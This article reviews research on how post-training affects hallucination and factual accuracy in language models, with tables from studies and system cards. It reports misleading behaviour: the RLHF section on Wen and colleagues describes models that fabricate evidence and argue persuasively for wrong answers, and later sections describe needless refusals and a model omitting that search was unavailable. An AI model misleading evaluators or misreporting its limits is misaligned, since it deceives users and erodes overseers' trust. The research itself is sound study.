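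Filtering the training data down to the facts a model knows best can lower its accuracy. A model trained on "highly known" facts scored 3.1 points lower than one trained on "maybe known" facts. Most of the difference came from test questions about maybe-known facts, on which the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. Models apparently need practice in retrieving facts they recall less reliably. Filtering also removes the questions that could train a model to answer "I don't know."

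Early stopping removes the need to grade every fact, but a model trained on many tasks may reach its best performance on each at a different point in training. It also keeps the model from learning most of the new facts, which is a drawback if the developer wanted to teach them.

Near the end of training, Dang and colleagues added a small number of facts the model had already learned. This restored much of the model's attention to names and substantially reduced its errors. The method requires finding only some of these facts, instead of checking the whole dataset. Replaying old facts worked less well in *How do language models learn facts?*, where mixing them into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss of earlier knowledge.

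Relabelling keeps the unknown questions but replaces their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. They reported how many test questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right, from which one can work out what happened to every 100 questions:

| Result per 100 test questions | True answers, early stopping | Relabelled, early stopping | True answers, 50 passes | Relabelled, 50 passes |
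|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.0 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| Wrong | 57.0 | 22.4 | 61.2 | 21.2 |
| Declined | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 44.4 |

At the early-stopping point, relabelling avoided about 35 wrong answers but also lost about 7 right ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. This is surely true for many uses, but the relabelled model would score lower on a test that gives no credit for declining to answer.

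The relabelled model declined 41% of the test questions, but Gekhman and colleagues had graded only 33% of them unknown. It therefore needlessly declined at least 8% of the test questions, which the base model could sometimes answer.

Relabelling is also much harder for long answers. A biography of a little-known person may contain some facts the model learned in pretraining and others it didn't, so replacing the whole text with "I don't know" would discard too much. Someone would have to rewrite it to remove only the unfamiliar details, and repeat the work for each new base model. Kang and colleagues considered this too expensive and used reinforcement learning for long answers instead. Schulman had also proposed reinforcement learning as a way to teach a model when to express uncertainty.

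## Experiments on reinforcement learning and invented facts

Schulman expected reinforcement learning to reduce invented facts because it scores the model's own answers. If a false answer scores lower than "I don't know", a model that guesses too often loses reward and should learn to guess less, and nobody has to find out beforehand which facts the model has learned. The argument assumes that something inside the model distinguishes a learned fact from a guess, which Schulman believed. It also assumes that whoever scores the answers can tell true ones from false ones, and other researchers doubt that human raters can do this reliably.

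### What human raters reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and how highly the reward model scores it. RLHF directly raises only the reward model's score. Human approval should rise too if the reward model predicts people's judgements well, but correctness will rise only if those judgements are also accurate. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, long or flattering. Another cited study found that a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

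These habits can easily lead raters to favor invented details. Suppose one answer says that two brothers founded a company in 1887, and another says only that the company dates from the late nineteenth century. A rater who doesn't check may well prefer the first. The training data include the rater's choice but not the reason for it, so the reward model may learn to score exact dates highly whether or not they are true.

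The problem can get worse as training continues. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* says that optimising an imperfect reward usually improves the real goal at first and then harms it. InstructGPT's reward was imperfect. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose judgements had not been used in training, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a better reward model could not have improved much on this.

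### InstructGPT's hallucination ratings

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to mark invented information in answers to customers' closed-domain prompts, such as requests to summarise a supplied text. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. That comparison combines the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, but the chart in OpenAI's announcement also shows the instruction-tuned models:

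| Model | Answers with invented information |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| Instruction tuning only (SFT) | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

Instruction tuning removed about four fifths of the hallucinations. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled the remaining rate, although InstructGPT still invented facts much less often than GPT-3. The paper gives a rate of 21% for InstructGPT and the announcement gives 17.2%, and neither explains the difference. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers had too few ratings to separate the three model sizes and combined their results.

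Longer answers could explain the increase. Labellers marked each answer as a whole, so an answer with more claims had more chances to fail. If each claim had a 2% chance of being invented, about 8% of four-claim answers and about 17% of nine-claim answers would contain an invention. Those rates are close to those in the table, even though the model would be just as reliable on each claim. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the length of these answers, but in discussing a different test they suggest that the instruction-tuned model's answers may have been very short.

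Overall, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the instruction-tuned model, even though their instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness first. Most of the prompts they judged were not closed-domain tasks, so this preference doesn't show that they liked invented facts. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's results on TruthfulQA, so its effect on truthfulness depended on the kind of question.

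### More detail, with more false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured the length of answers and the accuracy of their claims. For accuracy, they used FActScore, which automatically splits an answer into short factual claims, checks each one, and reports the percentage that are correct. Unlike InstructGPT's hallucination ratings, FActScore tests facts the model states from memory.

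The researchers tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. They then used DPO to train it on pairs of its own answers. The instruction-tuned model judged which answer in each pair was better, so the experiment tests a reward for general helpfulness without human raters.

They tested the models on biographies of 183 people, 241 factual requests from Alpaca Eval and 141 from FAVA. Each cell in the table gives the FActScore, followed in brackets by the average numbers of true and false claims per answer.

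| Model | Biographies | Alpaca Eval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five worked examples | 53.1 (15.3 true, 13.5 false) | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 (21.1 true, 26.8 false) | 38.6 (16.7 true, 29.0 false) | 54.4 (21.2 true, 25.8 false) |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3 (24.6 true, 35.0 false) | 41.6 (22.9 true, 34.6 false) | 52.9 (28.1 true, 26.8 false) |
| Factuality-aware SFT and DPO | 47.9 (25.9 true, 28.5 false) | 48.7 (24.1 true, 25.5 false) | 58.9 (29.0 true, 22.2 false) |

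Instruction tuning lowered the score on biographies by 8.4 points and doubled the number of false claims. DPO lowered the score by another 2.4 points. Some of the 8.4-point drop may be due to the prompt, since the base model's prompt included sample biographies to copy.

DPO made the answers longer, by 22% for biographies, 64% for Alpaca Eval and 69% for FAVA. It added false claims on all three tests, but it also added true ones. Subtracting the SFT row from the DPO row shows what the extra detail consisted of:

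| Test | True claims added per answer | False claims added per answer | Share of added claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 3.5 | 8.2 | 70% |
| Alpaca Eval | 6.2 | 5.6 | 47% |
| FAVA | 6.9 | 1.0 | 13% |

The effect of the same training therefore varied widely by subject. The claims the model added were mostly true on FAVA but mostly false on biographies. Whether the training made the model less factual also depends on the measure. On Alpaca Eval, DPO raised the share of correct claims by 3 percentage points but also added more than five false claims to the average answer.

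Tests with short answers can't detect this problem. DPO hardly changed the PopQA scores of most of the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models, but each PopQA question tests only a single fact. A model can keep its score and still include invented dates and prizes when it writes a biography.

#### Why true answers can be bad training data

Rewarding a model for more accurate answers can make it less accurate, as Lin and colleagues found in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. They let the base model write biographies with the help of retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used DPO to teach a model to prefer these biographies to the ones the base model wrote unaided. The resulting model scored only 23.5, with almost three false claims for every true one.

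The preferred biographies contained facts the model did not know, so it apparently learned to write as if it had documents in front of it. Schulman raised this objection to demonstrations, and it applies to preferences too. When the researchers instead used FActScore to choose between biographies the model had written without help, the model's score rose to 41.6. It matters who wrote the preferred answer as well as whether the answer is true. Ordinary RLHF is fairly safe in this respect because raters mostly compare answers from the models being trained, but developers who take preferred answers from a stronger model run the same risk.

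#### What the factuality-aware version recovered

The full FLAME method changes both stages of training, but only for instructions that call for facts. In the first stage, it replaces the human-written answers to these instructions with answers from the base model. In the second, it adds preference pairs that favor the answer with the larger share of correct claims, as scored by an automatic checker that uses retrieved text. The model itself writes both answers in each pair, so the preferred one contains no outside knowledge.

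On biographies, FLAME raised the score from 42.3 to 47.9, recovering about half of what ordinary training had lost. GPT-4 Turbo rated the FLAME model's answers to general instructions better than the ordinary model's 51.2% of the time, so the gain did not make the model less helpful. The FLAME model still made more than twice as many false claims per biography as the base model, partly because it wrote more.

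The factuality-aware model improved partly by saying less about obscure subjects. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the factuality-aware model wrote a shorter one. For a better-known actor, Ji Sung, both models gave detailed and mostly correct answers.

Training for facts alone reduced helpfulness more clearly. DPO with only the factual pairs, starting from the ordinary instruction-tuned model, cut false claims per biography to 23.9, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary DPO model only 40.8% of the time. This figure overstates the loss of helpfulness if GPT-4 Turbo favours detailed answers.

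### Answers that persuade without being correct

Lin and colleagues used a model as the judge, so their results can't show whether models trained with RLHF learn to exploit human raters' mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this with a reading-comprehension task. They took questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

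The researchers first tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate answers and arguments, then trained it with PPO. One version used a reward model trained on how people judged similar arguments when they had no time limit. Another used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

The researchers then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to read a question, the passage and the model's argument and decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know whether the argument came from the model before or after RLHF.

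| Reward model | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely improved in either case. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase there must come from the way it argued. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

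In that case, the evaluators may also have become more suspicious of correct answers. Let W be the change in the share of all questions on which they accepted a wrong answer, and R the change in the share on which they accepted a right one. If the model's accuracy had stayed exactly the same, then

$$W + R = 6.0, \qquad W - R = 15.6$$

because accepting a right answer raises approval but lowers the error rate. This gives W = 10.8 and R = −4.8. People accepted more wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones, so RLHF seems to have made the arguments a worse guide to the truth as well as more persuasive on the whole. The same calculation for the general reward model gives W = 8.4 and R = 1.0.

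Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' feedback to see how the model had misled them. After RLHF, the model quoted evidence selectively, made up supporting evidence, and built consistent but untrue arguments. Made-up evidence about a supplied passage is a closed-domain hallucination, and here it helped the model gain approval. Test scores would not show this, because accuracy did not fall and the usual formula would give an alignment tax of about zero.

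The time limit probably made the effect larger. Nobody can read nearly 4,000 words carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the argument. The model also had to argue for one answer even if it was unsure, whereas an assistant could admit doubt. But the task-specific model was trained on judgements made without a time limit, and it still misled people more than the general model did.

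A second experiment, on programming, gave similar results. The researchers had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. Human approval of its programs rose by 14.3 points, with hardly any gain in correctness, and evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

If human judgement is the weak point, a developer could use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of RLHF. In RLVR, a program checks each answer, so it can't reward a persuasive wrong answer, but it can still teach a model to guess.

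Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, showed this with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, and they used this reward rule:

| Problem | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no answer | impossible | 0 | 1 |

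In standard training every problem has an answer, so only the first row applies. Saying "I don't know" gets no reward, just like a wrong answer, while a guess is occasionally right. The reward therefore works against the instruction in the prompt. After standard training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems, down from 30%.

To counter this, the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of the training problems unanswerable. In one example, someone writes a series of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the series begins with 1, so the erased number is 7. The altered version omits that condition, so many answers are possible. The model with standard training answered 37, on the assumption that there were 18 numbers. A model trained on some unanswerable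 problems detected that information was missing and answered that it didn't know.

The next table compares standard training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, and UMWP contains unanswerable mathematics problems. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AMC23 contains 40 problems from American competitions in 2023.

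| Model | SelfAware, % declined | UMWP, % declined | GSM8K, % correct | AMC23, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 94 | 1 → 81 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9 → 99 | 8 → 85 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 → 35 | 0 → 4 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 → 70 | 0 → 79 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems before it learned to decline, but the others changed greatly. Accuracy in mathematics fell modestly by comparison. GSM8K has 1,320 questions, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's drop of 5 points on it is too large to be chance in the choice of questions. Its drop of 7 points on AMC23 amounts to about three problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell from about 55% to 45%.

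Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, and that this ability carried over from mathematics to factual questions. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because all 1,032 SelfAware questions in their test were unanswerable and all their answerable questions were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing points elsewhere. A score of 99% might therefore reflect good judgement or a habit of declining anything that isn't a mathematics problem.

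The low scores after standard training may also exaggerate how much the models hallucinate. A reply counted as declining only if it gave the exact phrase "I don't know" in a box. For example, SelfAware includes a question about where all aliens are located, and a model that replied that there is no evidence of aliens would have counted as failing to decline. SQuAD 2.0 has the same problem with correct refusals that don't use the expected words.

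The reward rule also treats wrong answers and needless refusals alike on problems that do have an answer. The paper doesn't report the two separately, so the lost points on GSM8K could come from new refusals or new wrong answers. Some needless refusals would not be surprising. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and judged about 13% of them faulty, so the training probably rewarded the model for declining some problems it could have solved.

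### A separate reward for declining

*TruthRL* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an honest refusal and −1 for a false answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the model answers one question four times. If three answers are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is −0.75, so declining scores above average and becomes more probable. If three are right and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.75 and declining becomes less probable. Training therefore pushes the model to decline questions it would usually get wrong and answer those it would usually get right, without anyone labelling in advance which questions it can answer. This is close to what Schulman had in mind.

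A binary reward, which treats declining like a wrong answer, can't do this. In the first group, all four answers would receive the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from the question. In the second, declining would still score lower than the correct answers. A binary reward can therefore only discourage declining, and in the *TruthRL* experiments it soon reduced declining almost to zero.

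With the three-way reward, the models still declined some questions. During training, they declined less often in groups where at least one sampled answer was correct, which suggests that the reward discourages some needless refusals. However, this trend within the training groups doesn't measure how often the finished model will decline a question it could have answered.

Training that rewards caution risks making a model needlessly cautious. Relabelling unknown facts had this effect in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, and RLHF can have it too. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was plain. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately because the result depended on factors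 such as the cannonball's size and weight.

These three-way rewards also require a reliable way to tell which answers are false. That is easy for mathematics problems and short factual questions with known answers, but much harder for a biography, where a checker has to find and test every claim. Even small changes to the checker can affect the model's score. When Lin and colleagues added a filter to skip sentences with nothing to verify, such as "Of course", the model's biography score fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the filter often misjudged which sentences needed checking.

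## What developers report about deployed models

In experiments on open models, reinforcement learning made a model guess more or decline to answer more, depending on the reward. The effect on the assistants people use every day is harder to determine because developers mostly publish scores for the finished product, although OpenAI made a partial exception for GPT-4.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

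OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF version on multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, so RLHF did not lower average accuracy on these questions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining.

This is weak evidence about reading comprehension, because InstructGPT's large losses came on tests with written answers. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 80.9 on one of these tests, DROP, when given three worked examples. But that score, from OpenAI's table of standard benchmarks, is for the base model. The table gives no score for the RLHF model, so it can't show whether RLHF lowered performance.

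On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement, as it had for InstructGPT. OpenAI notes in a footnote that it did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

OpenAI reports that post-training "hurts calibration significantly" in GPT-4. On part of MMLU, the company compared the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D with how often that option was right. The two generally matched in the base model, but matched much less well after RLHF.

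Accuracy can hold steady while this happens because it depends only on which option has the highest probability, whereas calibration depends on how high that probability is. Suppose training sharpens the probabilities by raising each one to a power k and rescaling them to add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,k}}$$

With k = 3, one question might change like this:

| Option | Probability before | Probability after |
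|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model picks A before and after training, so its exam score can't change. If the base model was well calibrated, answers like this one are right 40% of the time. The trained model gives them a 64% probability, so it is overconfident by 24 points. Anyone who used the probabilities to decide which answers to check by hand would now check too few.

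If training only sharpened the probabilities, a developer could undo the damage, in this example by taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling again. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tried this kind of correction, called temperature scaling, on several assistants. GPT-4's corrected probabilities were still much less well calibrated than the confidence it stated when asked. So uniform sharpening is probably not the whole problem, but a user who asks for a confidence level may get a more useful one than the probabilities suggest.

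The chat format may cause some of the overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reprints OpenAI's plots but cautions that they measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, which is different from calibration when a model writes freely.

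### More answers, right and wrong

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published the system card, or safety report, for its new models o3 and o4-mini. Like the earlier o1, these are reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The card gives results on SimpleQA, about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

OpenAI reports accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. Subtracting both from 100 gives the share of questions that the model presumably declined:

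| Test and model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right, as a share of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 75 |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 64 |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 43 |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 52 |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 | 49 |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 | 20 |

The subtraction is valid only if both figures are shares of all questions. OpenAI mentions accuracy on attempted answers in its description of the tests, but if the figures were shares of attempted answers, each pair would add up to about 100%, and o1's pair on PersonQA adds up to 63%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could search the web, though scores below 50% on short factual questions suggest that they couldn't.

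On PersonQA, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI says this is because o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false, but adds that more research is needed. The figures fit this explanation. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 declined to answer 29 fewer than o1, got 12 more right and got 17 more wrong. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, it declined 9 fewer, got 2 more right and got 7 more wrong.

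Whether o3 is better than o1 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On PersonQA, o3 gives 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the models tie when 12 = 17c, or c is about 0.7. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, o1 leads by 31 points to 26. On SimpleQA, o3 is ahead only if c is below about 0.3.

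For some users c is far above 1. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a legal tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations faced sanctions of more than $110,000. The rise presumably reflects lawyers' growing use of these tools as much as the tools' error rate, but the sanctions show how costly a confident invention can be.

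OpenAI says o4-mini's poor result is expected because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. I don't think that fully explains it. A model that knows less should decline more questions, but o4-mini declined fewer than half as many as o1 on PersonQA.

Shi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that gives no credit for declining to answer can almost eliminate the behavior, so the reward is a plausible cause here too. But the card doesn't describe how OpenAI rewarded either model for declining, and o1 and o3 may differ in many other ways.

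### The same word for different rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a closed-book test of its own in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. Of the remaining questions, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. If a is accuracy and h is this hallucination rate, then

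$$\text{wrong} = h(1-a), \qquad \text{declined} = (1-h)(1-a)$$

In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. karozieminski, a writer on Substack, later reported 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5. Those figures convert to the following results per 100 questions:

| Model and reasoning setting | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
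|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 64% | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 81% | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 86% | 57 | 37 | 6 |

The hallucination rate rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, reaching 86%, but the number of wrong answers fell by a quarter. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong, though it guessed at nearly all of those. Most readers who saw only the 86% rate would think GPT-5.5 was less accurate than GPT-5.

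The same post gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those models evidently declined to answer more readily, but one cannot calculate how often they were wrong without their accuracy. A low hallucination rate also doesn't imply high accuracy. *AA-Omniscience* lists Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 4.5 Haiku among the models with lower accuracy and low hallucination rates, and suggests that such models may suit systems that can look things up.

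OpenAI's own figures for the GPT-5 series look as if they describe a different technology. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had a grading model with web access check the claims in the answers:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
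| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was about 1% on OpenAI's measure and 81% on Artificial Analysis's. These figures can both be accurate because OpenAI counted every claim in answers to everyday requests, where most claims are easy to get right. Artificial Analysis chose questions hard enough that the best models missed most of them, and calculated the rate only from the questions each model missed. OpenAI's measure is better for estimating how often ChatGPT misleads people in ordinary use. The other is better for finding out what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which is the behaviour Schulman's argument concerns.

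The GPT-5 figures also show that progress isn't steady, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

### The models of 2026

Closed-book accuracy rose quickly in 2026. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced SimpleQA, which had some wrong reference answers, with a cleaned set of 1,000 questions that models answer without tools. Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% of these right in April 2026, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card. These scores aren't comparable with o3's 49% because the questions differ.

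In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic described a change much like the one from o1 to o3. On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers must have been wrong a little more often than right.

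Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow an operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) to assert something false if the harm seemed low. A closed-book test would miss this because it doesn't include instructions to say anything untrue.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI measured how often a new model made any error in the same conversations, and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. The rates appear only in a chart, and OpenAI warns that they are much higher than in normal use because it chose hard cases. OpenAI also used flagged conversations to test the smaller GPT-6 models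 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on 7 October.

This test uses questions that people really asked, which is an advantage. But choosing questions that older models failed favors a new model, just as the choice of questions in TruthfulQA put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models whose errors users had flagged, some of Astra's improvement comes from the choice of questions. Answer length may matter too, as it may have in InstructGPT's hallucination ratings. OpenAI adjusts its health benchmark scores for length and explains why, but it mentions no such adjustment here.

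Another test in the same card avoids part of this difficulty. OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message omitted the fact that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra. The test is simple, and a message that includes this fact may still contain false claims.

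Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best closed-book result. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that it leads version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. Voss gives its hallucination rate, from an update of 7 November 2026, as 4.2%, which is the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right.

If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, these two figures determine how many questions the model got right, got wrong and declined. Applying the 4.2% only to questions the model didn't get right, as in the original definition, gives about 56 right, 2 wrong and 42 declined out of 100. Applying it to all questions gives about 58 right, 4 wrong and 38 declined. GPT-5.5 had 57 right, 37 wrong and 6 declined on the earlier version of the test. The two versions may differ in difficulty, and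 the Carbon figures come from press reports, but neither point is likely to explain such a large gap in wrong answers.

A finished assistant can therefore answer as many hard factual questions as GPT-5.5 did while inventing very few answers. This suggests that high accuracy doesn't require frequent guessing, though it is weaker evidence about longer answers, such as biographies. Tom's Hardware expects a low hallucination score to be a selling point, which gives developers a reason to train specifically for this kind of test.

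### Scores without a base model

Since GPT-4, every comparison in this section, from o1 to Gemini 4 Carbon, has been between finished assistants. These can differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, so none of the comparisons measures an alignment tax.

An improvement over the previous model doesn't rule out an alignment tax. Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 by about 24 points on SimpleQA Verified, but that gain would be the same whether assistant training raised or lowered its score. If its base model would have scored 75%, the training lowered its score by about 5 points. If the base model would have scored 65%, the training raised it by about 5.

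The rise in wrong answers from o1 to o3 is just as hard to interpret. It could come from more reinforcement learning, a different base model, or a decision to make o3 refuse less often because users find refusals annoying.

Base-model accuracy would help, but readers would also need the number of wrong answers. Judged on accuracy alone, Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model would have looked 7 points worse, even though it gave 35 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

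Developers already test model variants that they never release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant, with reduced safety training, to test how well a model could run a covert influence campaign. Asking that variant and the released model the same closed-book questions would give a fair estimate of how much the safety training reduces factual recall. It would not measure the whole alignment tax, because the helpful-only variant has already been trained as an assistant, and anything lost in that training would be missing from both scores.

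## Attempts to remove the cost

A developer with both the base model and the finished assistant can measure an alignment tax directly, then change the training to reduce it. OpenAI's researchers tried this after the reading comprehension scores of their early RLHF models fell.

### Adding pretraining text

For PPO-ptx, Ouyang and colleagues added a pretraining term to the RLHF objective:

$$E_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

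The first part is the reward and KL penalty of ordinary PPO. In the new term, D_pretrain is GPT-3's pretraining text, and log π(x) is higher the better the model predicts a passage x from that text. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this term and is zero in ordinary PPO.

The model trained on eight pretraining passages for every customer prompt it answered. When the researchers tried four, its predictions of ordinary text often got worse as training went on. With 32, people seemed to like its answers more, but training took several times longer. Eight passages doubled the training time compared with plain PPO, but the whole PPO-ptx run for the 175B model still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

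The researchers chose γ by trying a range of values on the 1.3B model. Values of 20 or more recovered the losses on SQuAD and DROP. Larger values also lowered the reward, but human ratings hardly depended on the exact value, and the researchers used 27.8 for all three model sizes. Because they chose γ by looking at SQuAD and DROP, its success on those two tests could be partly due to tuning. But at 175B the mix also recovered all of the few-shot loss on QuAC and about three quarters of the loss on translation, two tests the researchers apparently did not use to choose γ.

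The smaller models show a limit of the method. These are the differences from GPT-3 in F1:

| Test and prompt | 1.3B, PPO | 1.3B, PPO-ptx | 6B, PPO | 6B, PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | −10.75 | −0.53 | −9.99 | +1.45 |
| DROP, few-shot | −3.82 | −1.54 | −2.97 | −0.69 |
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | −6.60 | −6.51 | −11.24 | −11.43 |
| DROP, zero-shot | −2.98 | −2.97 | −7.62 | −9.32 |

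Mixing in pretraining data removed most of the loss when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, it removed almost none, and the 6B model did slightly worse with the mix. The exception was the 175B model, which recovered much of its zero-shot loss on SQuAD.

One possible explanation is that a few-shot prompt resembles an ordinary document with a repeated format, so practice at predicting documents would keep the model good at continuing the pattern. A zero-shot prompt has no such pattern, so the model responds as it was trained to as an assistant, and the mix may not change that behavior. If so, part of what the mix preserves is the base model's response to worked examples, which is of little use to someone who asks a question without giving any.

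### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work

A simpler remedy would be to raise β, since the KL penalty already discourages change. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3B model with γ set to zero and the original GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, but scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

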